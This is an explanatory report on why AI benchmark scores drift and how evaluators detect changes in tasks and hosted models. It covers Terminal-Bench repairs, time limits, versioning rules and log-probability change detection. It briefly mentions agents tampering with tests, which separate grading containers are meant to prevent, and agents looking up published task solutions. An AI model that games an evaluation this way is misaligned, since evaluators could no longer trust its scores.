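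The most reliable way to detect drift was to rerun the reference solution. Buchanan's workflow builds the task's environment, runs the reference solution and then runs the tests. If a solution that passed at release now fails, although the task's files are the same, something outside those files has probably changed. A tight time limit or an unreliable test can also make a correct solution fail, so a maintainer has to read the error and repeat the run to identify the cause. A fingerprint computed from the task's files would not reveal drift, because drift doesn't change those files.

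Language models were poor at using the task files and earlier attempts to recognize drift. Buchanan and colleagues measured agreement between AI auditors with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Claude Code and Codex, the coding harnesses of Anthropic and OpenAI, had a kappa of 0.80 when they assigned each task its main defect or none. Cheaper models had kappas between 0.21 and 0.41 when they judged whether a task had drifted. Across all kinds of defect, the workflow's flags matched 71.4% of the 28 tasks that the maintainers eventually repaired, and 57.1% of its flags were for such tasks. That works out to 20 correct flags out of 35. A human therefore has to review each flag, and the workflow lets agents propose repairs but not apply them.

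Rerunning the reference solution can miss drift that doesn't break it. The paper states that every drift defect broke the reference solution, but the team relied on this check to find drift, so they would have tended to miss drift that left the solution working. For example, a new library release might add a function that does most of a task in one line, making the task much easier while the old solution still passes.

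Drift can also make a test too lenient. In a typesetting task called overfull-hbox, a broken build left the tests with no correct answer to compare against, so they accepted outputs they should have rejected. After the repair, the agents' pass rate fell from 53.3% to 36.7%.

### What the repairs did to the scores

The maintainers released the repaired tasks as Terminal-Bench 2.1 in May 2026. Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both versions. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, a page by a data company that helps fund the benchmark, lists scores for 14 of them, including these:

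| Model and harness | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 58.0% | 70.1% | +12.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Terminus 2 | 62.9% | 63.8% | +0.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini CLI | 47.4% | 56.9% | +9.5 |
| GPT-5.4, Codex | 76.0% | 77.3% | +1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Terminus 2 | 37.8% | 36.9% | −0.9 |

Terminus 2 is the benchmark's own simple harness. On version 2.0, Opus 4.6 scored 4.9 points higher with Terminus 2 than with Claude Code, but on version 2.1 it scored 6.3 points higher with Claude Code.

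Repairing 28 tasks raised the average score on the full benchmark by about 4.2 points, and five of those tasks account for 3.4 of the points. These figures come from the pass rates that Buchanan's team gives for each repaired task, averaged over agents. The five tasks had pass rates of at most 15% before the repair and more than 50% after it. One of them asks for a single file that works as both C and Python, and its pass rate rose from 5% to 80% after a change to the tests alone. Agents had already been solving these tasks, but the tests had been rejecting their answers. Agents that seldom solve hard tasks gained little, because 19 of the 28 repaired tasks were hard.

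Repairing drift hardly helped the agents. Eight of the 12 drift tasks had no other defect, and the average pass rate on those eight fell from 44.8% to 40.2% after the repairs. Part of the fall is due to the typesetting task. For four of the others, only the reference solution was repaired, so the test itself didn't change, yet the agents' pass rates were between 0 and 7 points lower the second time. This roughly indicates how much these rates vary by chance. Drift had broken the stored solutions to these tasks, but an agent can read an error message and try another version of a package, which a fixed script can't do. A broken reference solution therefore shows that a task needs attention, but it doesn't show that agents have been scoring too low on it.

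The ranking of the 19 agents changed much less than their scores. Buchanan and colleagues report a Spearman rank correlation of 0.958 between the two versions. If no agents tie, the formula is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of agents and $d_i$ is the number of places that agent $i$ moves. With 19 agents, a correlation of 0.958 means that the squared moves add up to 48. Twelve agents moving two places each while the other seven stayed put would give the same figure. The largest actual move was three places. So a correlation that looks nearly perfect still leaves plenty of room for neighbors to swap.

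The correlation was also easier to achieve because the agents' scores ranged widely, from under 40% to over 75%, and 61 of the 89 tasks were the same in both versions. Chance variation between runs probably caused some of the swaps.

In its own repaired version, Terminal-Bench 2.0 Verified, Z.ai had changed the containers for all 89 tasks so that they would run properly with Claude Code, which had crashed when a small system utility was missing. Z.ai reported that these changes alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. When an instruction and a test disagreed, Z.ai usually rewrote the instruction to say what the test checked. Buchanan's team more often rewrote the test to accept any correct solution, because telling the agent what the test expects gives away part of the answer. Z.ai also added a warning to five tasks that the agent couldn't read images directly, which is true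 of only some models. The maintainers of version 2.1 avoided changes made for one harness, so that every agent would face the same task.

### Longer time limits

Evaluators have also disagreed over time limits since Terminal-Bench's first version. In September 2025, the company OpenBlock Labs submitted a score that would have led the leaderboard. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) explains that the company had given every task 30 minutes, although most had a limit of five. Its agent therefore had more time than allowed on 75 of the 80 tasks and less on three. The maintainers withdrew the score, saying they believed the company had acted in good faith. The company resubmitted with the correct limits within a day or so and still took first place, so the extra time hadn't decided the ranking.

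Time limits can matter much more. In Buchanan's tests of version 2.1 at the standard limits, more than half of failed attempts ran out of time. The share ranged from 18% in Google's Gemini CLI harness to 68% in Claude Code. The benchmark's tests grade whatever the agent has left behind when time runs out, and 11.8% of the timed-out attempts passed. These figures exclude roughly 27% of the original attempts, which ended in faults such as crashed containers or interruptions at the model provider.

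Buchanan and colleagues then gave some of the agents up to 32 times the standard time limit. At the standard limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in Terminus 2, but most of that gap disappeared with the longer limit. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. In an earlier version of the paper, Buchanan, Linderman and Re put the largest gap at 29.9 points and concluded that it arose mostly because Terminus 2 was slower, not because it was less able to guide the model to a solution.

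Extra time helped some agents more than others. Small models with public weights, such as Qwen 3.5 9B, solved more tasks as the time limit rose but leveled off well below the stronger models. GLM 5.1 also solved eight more tasks on version 2.1 of the benchmark than on version 2.0, overtaking GPT-5.4, whose score hardly changed. Because of the cost, the team tested only some of its agents with longer time limits, so nobody knows whether the other harness gaps on the leaderboard would close in the same way.

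A time limit also makes a score depend on how quickly the provider's servers run the model. Suppose an agent needs 50 steps to solve a task with a 15-minute limit. At 15 seconds per step it finishes in 12.5 minutes, but at 20 seconds per step it would need almost 17 minutes, so it fails. Anthropic noticed that pass rates seemed to vary with the time of day, probably because its servers respond more slowly under heavy traffic, though it had not measured the effect. A developer can reserve hardware for its own evaluations, which outside evaluators usually can't do.

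In August 2026 the maintainers all but removed this constraint by giving every task in Terminal-Bench 4.0 eight hours, a limit that frontier models rarely or never reach. They chose the resource settings using Anthropic's method, which starts by running the tasks with far more than they should need. The change followed evidence that some tasks in version 3.0 had unfair limits. In Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026), Justin Bauer, one of the benchmark's reviewers, writes that agents were failing some tasks because the budget didn't cover the work. A few tasks couldn't be solved as written, even though they had passed every check before release.

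Terminal-Bench Challenges, a sister benchmark announced in June 2026, has no limits on time, memory or processors (Terminal-Bench, 2026). In testing, agents often started a full test suite that took more than 20 minutes when a few targeted tests would have been enough. Without a time limit, this inefficiency may not affect the score.

The longer limit is better for testing whether an agent can solve the task at all, because slow agents need time to finish. If the claim is that the agent can solve it while an engineer waits, the limit should be short, because a slower harness is worse for that purpose. Reporting cost and time with the score helps readers interested in either claim. On the version 4.0 leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol both scored 58.2%, but the full run cost about $3,300 for Astra and $600 for Sol.

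### Rerun, regrade or reuse

Frequent repairs make a benchmark more accurate, but they also mean that older scores came from a test that no longer exists. Snorkel AI's reference page, *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, gives the benchmark's history. The last column shows the scores of one agent, Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code.

| Version | Released | Tasks | Main change | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May 2025 | 80 | First release | |
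| 2.0 | November 2025 | 89 | Harder tasks, more checking | |
| 2.1 | May 2026 | 89 | 28 tasks repaired | 83.8% |
| 3.0 | July 2026 | 74 | New set of harder tasks | 33.8% |
| 4.0 | August 2026 | 66 | 8 tasks removed, about 20 revised, longer time limits | 44.5% |

A claim such as "Fable 5 scores 44.5% on Terminal-Bench" can't be interpreted without the version number. Which agent ranks higher can also depend on the version. GPT-5.6 Sol was 0.6 points ahead of Fable 5 on version 3.0 but 7.2 points behind on 4.0, although differences in the models' effort settings may have contributed. Removing tasks can also change scores. An agent that solves 30 of 74 tasks scores 40.5%. If the maintainers then drop two easy tasks that it always solved, its score falls to 38.9% (28 of 72), even though the agent is no worse.

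Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks* proposes a rule for deciding which old results remain usable. The rule uses software-style version numbers with three parts, such as 4.0.0. A change to anything the agent works with, such as the instruction, files, tools, memory or time, raises the first number, and evaluators must rerun the agent on that task. A change to the grader alone raises the second number, and they can regrade the saved outputs. A change that shouldn't affect any result raises the third number, and they reuse the old scores. The rule applies to each task separately, and the benchmark's version number follows the largest change to any task.

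In this invented example, version 2.0.0 of a benchmark has 100 tasks. An agent attempted each task five times and passed 310 of the 500 attempts, so its stored score is 62%. The table lists three updates separately.

| Update | New version | Stored attempts | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten tasks get 6 GB of memory instead of 2 GB | 3.0.0 | Rerun 50, reuse 450 | 64.0% if ten more pass |
| A corrected grader accepts a valid answer format on four tasks | 2.1.0 | Regrade 20, reuse 480 | 63.6% if eight more pass |
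| A maintainer fixes an error in the documentation | 2.0.1 | Reuse 500 | 62.0% |

The memory change requires new attempts because an old failure doesn't show what the agent would have done with 6 GB. It might have installed a library that used to crash the container. Even the attempts that passed need repeating, since the agent might now choose a different approach. The corrected grader doesn't change the agent's part of the test, so evaluators can run the new tests on the saved files, which takes almost no compute. The documentation fix doesn't affect the score unless agents see that text, in which case it changes the prompt and requires a rerun.

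In all three cases, the 62% score is still correct for version 2.0.0, but it can't go in the same column as scores from 3.0.0. If the maintainers released all three updates together, affecting different tasks, the benchmark would become 3.0.0, but evaluators would need to rerun only the 50 attempts. This can save a lot of money, since a full run of Claude Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 costs about $4,700.

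Regrading is possible only if the evaluator kept the agent's outputs and can grade them separately. Since version 3.0, Terminal-Bench has run the agent and the tests in separate containers. It saves the agent's files, such as database snapshots and music scores, and copies them into the second container. This separation also makes it harder for an agent to tamper with the tests. The versioning rule gives maintainers a reason to repair a mismatch by rewriting the test (Buchanan's approach) rather than the instruction (Z.ai's), because a new test requires only a regrade, while a new instruction requires a rerun. Version 2.1 predates the rule, under which its new memory limits and instructions would have made it version 3.0.

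Snorkel AI's 2.1 page also lists a version 4.1, on which Opus 5.5 scored 65.8%, up from 64.8% on 4.0. If the version number follows the rule and the tasks are the same, only the graders changed. With five attempts at each of 66 tasks, the difference is three more successes in 330 attempts.

The rule has gaps. It puts "pinning moving dependencies" in the reuse category, which is right only if the pinned version is the one that earlier agents received. If a package changed in June and the maintainers pin the new release in August, attempts from May ran in a different environment and should count as out of date. The version number also doesn't cover how an evaluator enforces the resource limits, and Anthropic's 6-point spread occurred entirely within version 2.0. A hosted model may also have changed between the reused attempts and the new ones, so the combined score could describe two different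 models. A stored score therefore needs the benchmark version, the dates of its attempts and the resource limits in force. It may also need the name of a subset, because Harbor, the software that runs the benchmark, offers smaller sets of version 3.0 tasks for evaluators who don't have GPUs or can't run several containers together.

### Pinned tasks and the live internet

Benchmark designers could eliminate most drift by cutting off internet access and storing a copy of every package and web page that a task needs. An agent tested in December would then face the same task as one tested in May, so a changed website could not explain a difference in their scores. Outsiders could also repeat the test years later, which makes published scores easiest to check on this kind of benchmark.

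The case against pinning is that programmers doing real work look things up, install current packages and deal with documentation that has moved. Coping with a changed package is a useful skill that a fully pinned benchmark can't measure. *TerminalWorld* (2026) argues that tasks in existing command-line benchmarks often differ from what developers really do, so high scores may not reflect competence at routine work. After a few years, pinned tasks also test whether an agent can use old software.

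Terminal-Bench 3.0 gives agents open internet access, on the grounds that agents best demonstrate their capabilities with all their tools. It tells them not to look for solutions to the specific task, an instruction its maintainers call "surprisingly effective". The instruction isn't a complete safeguard, and the maintainers removed two tasks while preparing version 4.0 because solutions had become public.

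*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that each step toward realism gives evaluators more to check. With a fixed list of questions, evaluators mainly worry that the model has seen the answers, but with a live environment they also have to consider everything the agent can read or change during the test. In one of the paper's examples, the task was to find an efficient way of sorting numbers, for which the best known design was already public. The agent submitted that design and got full marks, with no sign that it had searched for a solution itself. Cutting off internet access might not have helped, since a model can also remember a published answer from training.

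Benchmark developers can pin some dependencies and leave others live. Buchanan and colleagues remove outside dependencies where they can and pin the rest. Developers should always pin the tests and the correct answers, because a broken grader doesn't make a task more realistic. Packages that the solution requires are also good candidates for pinning. The agent can still use the live internet for everything else, though the task's difficulty may then change as the internet does.

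If a benchmark stays live, evaluators can run the reference solution on the same day as the agent and discard or repair any task where it fails. They can also rerun an older agent alongside the new one. If the old agent scored 50% in May and scores 56% in December under the same settings, the tasks may have become easier, which would explain part of the new agent's lead over the May score. This comparison requires the old agent in its original form, which is easy to guarantee for a model with public weights and much harder for one that a company hosts.

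## Monitoring hosted models for changes

The developers of most leading models don't release the weights, so outsiders use these models through an endpoint, a network address where a provider serves a named model, and can't see what runs behind it. Other companies host open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, for customers who don't want to run them themselves. In both cases, an evaluator who tests the same model name in May and in December relies on the provider not to have changed the system between tests.

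### What a model name fixes

In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) argue that customers of a hosted open-weight model are using a service that depends on the provider and the date as well as the model version. They found that speed, text-length limits and error handling vary between hosts of the same model, but they did not compare answer quality.

Besides choosing the engine and the hardware, a host can quantize the weights (store them in fewer bits to save memory) or change the system prompt, the instructions placed before the user's input. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists three incidents in 2025 in which the version of Grok on the social network X ran with a modified system prompt. Grok's developer blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

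Even the weights behind a hosted model's name can change. On January 29, 2026, the hosting company Together AI began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. It recorded the switch in its public changelog, but a program still using the old name would have kept running without an error.

Companies that serve their own models make firmer promises. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* states that the company does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID and gives each updated version a new ID. But the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change, and Anthropic warns that this occasionally causes "minor differences in observable behavior". Anthropic's Jason Clinton had earlier gone further, saying that every copy of the model ran "exactly the same software" and that the files were the same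 as at launch (quoted in Willison 2024).

Google says only that its stable models "usually don't change". Its "latest" model names switch to each new release, with two weeks' notice by email. OpenAI's *Changelog* shows that a similar name, chat-latest, switched to a new snapshot in June, August and October 2026, so a score for chat-latest means little without the test date.

| Company | Name that should stay fixed | Name that moves | Minimum notice before withdrawal |
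|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | claude-sonnet-4-6 | claude-sonnet-4-5 | 60 days |
| OpenAI | gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | chat-latest | 6 months for most models, about 2 weeks for previews |
| Google | gemini-3.5-flash | "latest" names | 2 weeks for previews |

Anthropic's claude-sonnet-4-5 was an alias for the most recent dated version of that model. Anthropic dropped dates from its model IDs with the 4.6 generation, so claude-sonnet-4-6 is a fixed version.

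OpenAI's responses can also include a system fingerprint, a code that represents the configuration the model ran on. Microsoft, which serves OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, tells customers to watch the fingerprint for changes because even a fixed random seed does not guarantee the same output. In *AI model fingerprints are not unique*, a post on OpenAI's forum from the GPT-3.5 era, a developer reports getting two different fingerprints from four requests to the same model name. A new fingerprint might therefore mean an update or just a different server. OpenAI's *Chat* reference page now marks the fingerprint field as deprecated.

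### The same weights on different hosts

In August 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis compared the performance of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, across hosts. It ran the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME mathematics competition 32 times on each host, with reasoning effort set to high. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reports the median scores. Six hosts scored 93.3% (28 problems), Amazon scored 83.3% and Microsoft's Azure scored 80.0%. CompactifAI, which serves highly compressed models and advertises that they keep their original accuracy, scored 36.7%.

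With 32 runs per host, chance can't explain a 13-point gap. A Microsoft engineer confirmed that Azure had been running an old version of vLLM that ignored the reasoning-effort setting, so every request ran at medium effort. Epoch AI's comparison of hosts, described in the first section, found a similar fault in requests to Amazon's Bedrock. Microsoft fixed the problem on August 14, and by August 20 Azure also scored 93.3%. Anyone who had published the 80% score could not have reproduced it a week later on the same endpoint, although the model's weights had not changed.

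OpenAI now publishes a compatibility test that hosts can run on their own gpt-oss service to check, among other things, whether they have set up tool calls correctly.

Many researchers reach these hosts through a router, a service that sends each request to one of them. OpenRouter, a popular router, spreads requests across hosts by default, so a single benchmark run can use several. Hosts may also cap answers at different lengths. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which gave language models a graduate economics exam, excluded at least one host for each of twelve models, mostly because the hosts capped answers below the 32,000 tokens the study requested. A model that reasons at length would run out of tokens on such a host and lose marks.

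Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026), in *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, asked eight open-weight models to label the ideology of sentences from British party manifestos, repeating each request 100 times at temperature 0. They sent the requests through OpenRouter, which passed them to 33 hosting companies. Depending on the model, between 26% and 92% of the sentences got the same label all 100 times. When the researchers ran five model configurations on their own hardware, every sentence got the same label on every repeat.

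Agreement across all 100 repeats is a strict standard. If each label independently had a 99% chance of being the usual one, only 37% of sentences would get the same label every time ($0.99^{100}$). So the 26% figure doesn't mean that most labels were unreliable, and the effect on an average over many sentences could be small.

For five of the eight models, most of the variance arose within individual providers, so the usual advice to restrict the router to one provider would have helped less than one might expect. Higton and colleagues recommend reporting as much as possible about the hosting and keeping the raw responses.

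### Tracking log probabilities

Rerunning a benchmark regularly is an obvious way to detect changes. DailyBench, a 2025 project, tested five models four times a day, but it cost $5 a day and stopped after 40 days. Chauvin and colleagues found a much cheaper way to detect changes, using the log probabilities that some endpoints return with each token.

A log probability is the natural logarithm of a token's probability, so 50% becomes −0.69 and 10% becomes −2.30. Some endpoints return it for the 5 to 20 most probable next tokens. The values vary slightly between identical requests because of batch effects and differences between servers, so a monitor has to compare averages. The method sends the prompt "x" several times in each of two periods and asks for one token of output each time. If $a_i$ is the average log probability of token $i$ in the earlier period, $b_i$ is its average in the later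 one, and $m$ tokens appear in the lists, the test statistic is

$$S=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}|a_i-b_i|$$

When a token is missing from one response's list, the method gives it the lowest value on that list, since its true value can't be higher. In this invented example, the monitor sends four requests in each period:

| Next token | Average before | Average after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
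| A | −0.50 (61%) | −0.60 (55%) | 0.10 |
| B | −1.20 (30%) | −1.10 (33%) | 0.10 |
| C | −2.40 (9%) | −2.20 (11%) | 0.20 |

Here $S$ is 0.40/3, or 0.133. A permutation test shows whether chance could easily produce a difference this large. It pools the eight responses, splits them into two groups of four in each of the 70 possible ways, and recalculates $S$ each time. If no response is more than 0.02 from its period's average, only the true split and the same split with the groups swapped give 0.133, because every other split mixes old responses with new ones and brings the averages closer together. The p-value is then 2/70, or 0.03. With three requests per period there are only 20 splits, so the p-value could not fall below 0.10.

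To test the method, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five models with up to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned some versions (trained them further on a few conversations) and changed others by removing weights or adding random noise to the weights. They compared the method with two alternatives: model equality testing, which compares longer texts, and repeating 100 algebra questions. The table gives each method's AUC, the chance that a changed model produces a larger test statistic than an unchanged one. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect method 1.

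| Method | Prompts | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | One letter, one token back | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 100 questions, five tokens back | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 25 prompts, 50 tokens back | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs are calculated for a monitor that sends each prompt once an hour at GPT-4.1 prices. The tests used ten samples per prompt from each version, so collecting a new set at that rate would take ten hours.

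The intervals for the top two AUCs overlap, so log-probability tracking has a much clearer advantage in price than in overall accuracy. It does detect much smaller changes than the other two methods. It reliably detected the removal of about 0.1% of a model's weights, whereas the algebra questions needed about 6% to be removed and model equality testing needed half. It could usually detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. All three methods performed poorly on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. One step of LoRA moved a small Qwen model's weights about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary fine-tuning.

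### 37 suspected changes

Chauvin and colleagues then sent the prompt every hour to 189 endpoints from ten providers, over more than four months in 2025. They started and stopped monitoring some endpoints at different times, for a total of 42.8 endpoint-years, or an average of 83 days per endpoint.

With the usual 5% threshold, testing 189 endpoints every hour would give about 227 false alarms a day even if nothing changed. The researchers instead compared each day's 24 responses with the previous day's and counted a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. An $S$ of 1.0 means token probabilities have moved by a factor of about 2.7 on average. The change in the invented example, where $S$ was 0.133, would not have counted.

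Monitoring detected 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of these, 34 were on open-weight models, which made up most of the sample but also changed more often. The provider totals imply about 1.1 changes per endpoint per year for open-weight models, compared with 0.3 for the endpoints of OpenAI, xAI and Azure. If changes are spread evenly, there is about a 40% chance that a hosted open-weight model's service will have changed when someone repeats a test after six months.

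OpenAI's own 19 endpoints showed no changes. They were monitored for only 6.9 endpoint-years in total, so a true rate of up to about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year is still plausible.

No provider confirmed any of the changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply to the researchers' questions about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The strict threshold makes it unlikely that many of the 37 detected changes were noise, but some may have been harmless. On one Chutes endpoint, the names of the returned tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software converts tokens to text.

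An alarm also doesn't show that a benchmark score has changed. A small fine-tuning run can shift the probability of a token after "x" without changing any answer on GPQA Diamond. Scores can also change without an alarm. If a provider shortened answers when its servers were busy, scores on long problems might fall while the first token stayed the same. Evaluators can use the alarm to decide when to rerun the benchmark, which costs far less than rerunning it every day.

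Most endpoints can't be monitored this way, because only 164 of 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter (23%) returned log probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI also set a 16-token minimum on output from its GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter, which made each probe more expensive.

### Tests that need only text

Model equality testing works on any endpoint that returns text. Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin developed it for a different question, whether an endpoint is serving the model it claims to serve. They collect many responses to the same prompts from the endpoint and from a trusted copy of the model, and measure how similar the responses are with a function $k$, which depends on how many token positions match. If $x$ and $x'$ come from the trusted copy and $y$ and $y'$ from the endpoint, the difference between the two sources is

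$$\text{average } k(x,x') + \text{average } k(y,y') - 2\times\text{average } k(x,y)$$

One test compares a hosted model's responses with those of a trusted copy. Suppose two responses from the same source match at 60% of positions on average, but responses from different sources match at only 50%. The test adds the two same-source rates and subtracts twice the cross-source rate, which gives 0.6 + 0.6 − 1.0, or 0.2. If the sources behave identically, the result differs from zero only by chance. The test found that 11 of 31 commercial Llama endpoints differed from the trusted copy, and *AgentProv* (2026) cites this finding in support of its own auditing method.

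Sampling at temperature 1 makes the texts vary so much that small changes are hard to see. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, get around this by choosing prompts for which the two most probable next tokens are tied. If the gap between their $z$ values is $g$, the probability of the leading token is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-g/T}}$$

When the choice is between two tokens with equal logits, each has a 50% probability at any temperature. If an update opens a gap of 0.01 between the logits, the probability of the higher one rises to only 50.25% at $T=1$, but to 99.995% at $T=0.001$. At a very low temperature, a tiny change in the model can therefore greatly change how often it picks each token.

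Exact ties for the most likely next token should almost never occur, but rounding makes them common. The same rounding that makes benchmark scores hard to repeat also lets the researchers detect changes in a hosted model. They send thousands of very short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keep those that give more than one answer. They then sample five of these prompts 50 times each to record how often each answer appears. To check the model later, they sample each of the five prompts three times and compare the answer frequencies with the original ones.

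On an expanded set of altered models, the method reached an AUC of 0.90 with a full check every hour, at a cost of $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. Model equality testing at temperature 0 reached 0.61 for the same cost and 0.88 for $67 a year. Log-probability tracking was still slightly better where it was available.

The researchers found tied prompts for up to 78% of the 131 commercial endpoints they searched. In a separate trial, they checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. They took only three samples per prompt, and a prompt that still gives each of two answers half the time will give three identical answers a quarter of the time. They therefore counted a change only if the shift lasted at least four days. Eight endpoints changed, including Together AI's Mistral endpoint. The company's changelog confirms the Mistral change. Two others, which served DeepSeek-V3-0324 on other hosts,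 changed at about the time Together redirected that model to a newer version, so those hosts may have made the same switch.

Neither of these cheap methods works as designed on some of the newest commercial models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does not return log probabilities or let users set the temperature. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* states that the company removed the temperature setting from its API in October 2026, and that recent models already rejected non-default values. Hidden reasoning is another obstacle, because the first token a user sees may follow thousands of hidden ones. Model equality testing still works at the default temperature, but it costs more and misses small changes.

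Newer text-based tests are mostly designed to detect substitution, in which a provider bills for one model and serves a cheaper one. *API-TAIL* (2026) is meant to catch providers that substitute on only a fraction of requests. It checks for individual responses that the advertised model would have been very unlikely to write, since an honest provider's settings tend to shift all responses rather than just a few. AgentProv checks which tool the model chooses in a given situation, and in its tests it correctly identified all 630 pairs of different models as different.

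AgentProv examines tool use because a provider's system prompt changes the wording of answers, which can make text-based tests wrongly flag an honest provider. That is a good reason to ignore system prompts when looking for fraud. But someone checking whether an old score still holds needs the more sensitive tests, because a new system prompt can change the score even if the model is the one advertised. Proving which model ran is a separate problem that requires the provider's cooperation.

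### Faults that providers reported themselves

On September 22, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Three days later it announced that it had fixed an image-encoding bug that had degraded both models' understanding of images, and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. Image benchmark scores from before the fix may therefore understate the current performance of the models offered under the same names. A monitor that sends only the letter "x" would probably have missed the bug because it sends no images.

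In September 2025, Anthropic published an account of several infrastructure bugs. Some requests had gone to misconfigured servers. Chauvin and colleagues cite the bugs as an example of faults that went undetected for weeks, even though they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak.

How much such a fault lowers a score depends on how the router assigns requests. Suppose a model answers 70% of single questions correctly on a healthy server and 40% on a faulty one. If 16% of questions go to the faulty server, the score falls by 4.8 points. Agents are more exposed because each attempt takes many requests. If an attempt takes 31 requests, roughly as in the SWE-bench experiment, and each has an independent 16% chance of reaching the faulty server, more than 99% of attempts would include at least one response from it. If the router instead kept each attempt on one server, 16% of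 attempts would run entirely on the faulty one.

### Changed behavior and lost capability

The best-known dispute about a changing model dates from 2023. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. Its accuracy at recognizing prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers took this as proof that OpenAI had made the model worse.

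Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, replied that the tests had detected a change in behavior, not a loss of capability. Every number in the first test was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", whatever the number. On a test with equal numbers of primes and non-primes, both versions would score about 50%. The programs had stopped running mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its code, and the test ran the marks along with the code without checking whether the code itself was correct.

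Chen and colleagues later added non-primes to the test and still found that accuracy fell, from 84% to 51%. The reply did not explain the whole decline, but it showed that the original numbers could not support a claim about capability. The June version was still worse for customers whose software ran the model's code directly.

OpenAI gave the two versions different dated names, so the researchers could run them side by side. When a provider changes a model without changing its name, as happened at Together AI and Azure, an evaluator has only the old version's saved outputs. Those may not be enough to distinguish a lost ability from a change in how the model tends to respond.

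### What an update does to an old score

After a model is updated, as after a benchmark is repaired, an old score still describes the old version. Applying it to the new version requires a new test, even if the model's name is the same.

An evaluator can measure the effect of an update by running the old and new versions under the same conditions, but only until the provider withdraws the old one. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, 2026, 14 months after the date in its name, and Claude Opus 4.5 is due to follow on January 22, 2027. OpenAI plans to shut down o3 on December 11, 2026. After that, outsiders will generally be unable to test o3 on the 23 SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI left out of its original test.

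Providers can also give less notice than their standard minimum. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, with an exception for safety and compliance, but it announced the January 2027 shutdown of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 only three months ahead. A laboratory that wants to repeat an agent benchmark nine times may need much of that time to fund and complete the runs.

A withdrawn model sometimes remains available elsewhere. Amazon Bedrock sets its own retirement dates, and AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* says at least six months will pass between a model's legacy notice and its retirement. But new customers can't use a legacy model, so this mainly helps evaluators who already have access. OpenAI says some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown.

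Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It acknowledges that researchers lose access when it retires a model, and hopes to make past models available again at some point. Even then, evaluators would run the old weights on newer servers, possibly with different sampling code and safety filters. This would test whether a score can be reproduced in a different setup, but could not recreate the original setup.

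Scores for open-weight models are easier to recheck in the long run than scores for closed models, even though hosted versions of open-weight models change more often. Anyone who has kept the weights can run them again, and an evaluator who also recorded the inference engine, settings and hardware can come close to the original conditions. Once a closed model is retired, outsiders can usually recheck only the grading, and only if the evaluator saved the model's answers.

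## What happened when outsiders checked published scores

While a company still offers a model, anyone with access and enough money can rerun a published benchmark and compare their score with the published one. If the scores differ, nobody can tell why from the scores alone. The outsider may have tested a different model, set it up differently or used different tasks, one side may have made a mistake, or the gap may be due to chance.

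### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games with no stated rules or goal, so an agent has to work out both by playing. In September 2026, OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported that the new model scored 99.9% on the benchmark. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, tested the model on games it keeps private. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

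The harnesses differ in what the model remembers. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can continue it. For example, a model might work out on its 20th move that touching a blue tile opens a door. Under the Standard harness, it will know this on its 200th move only if it wrote that in its notes.

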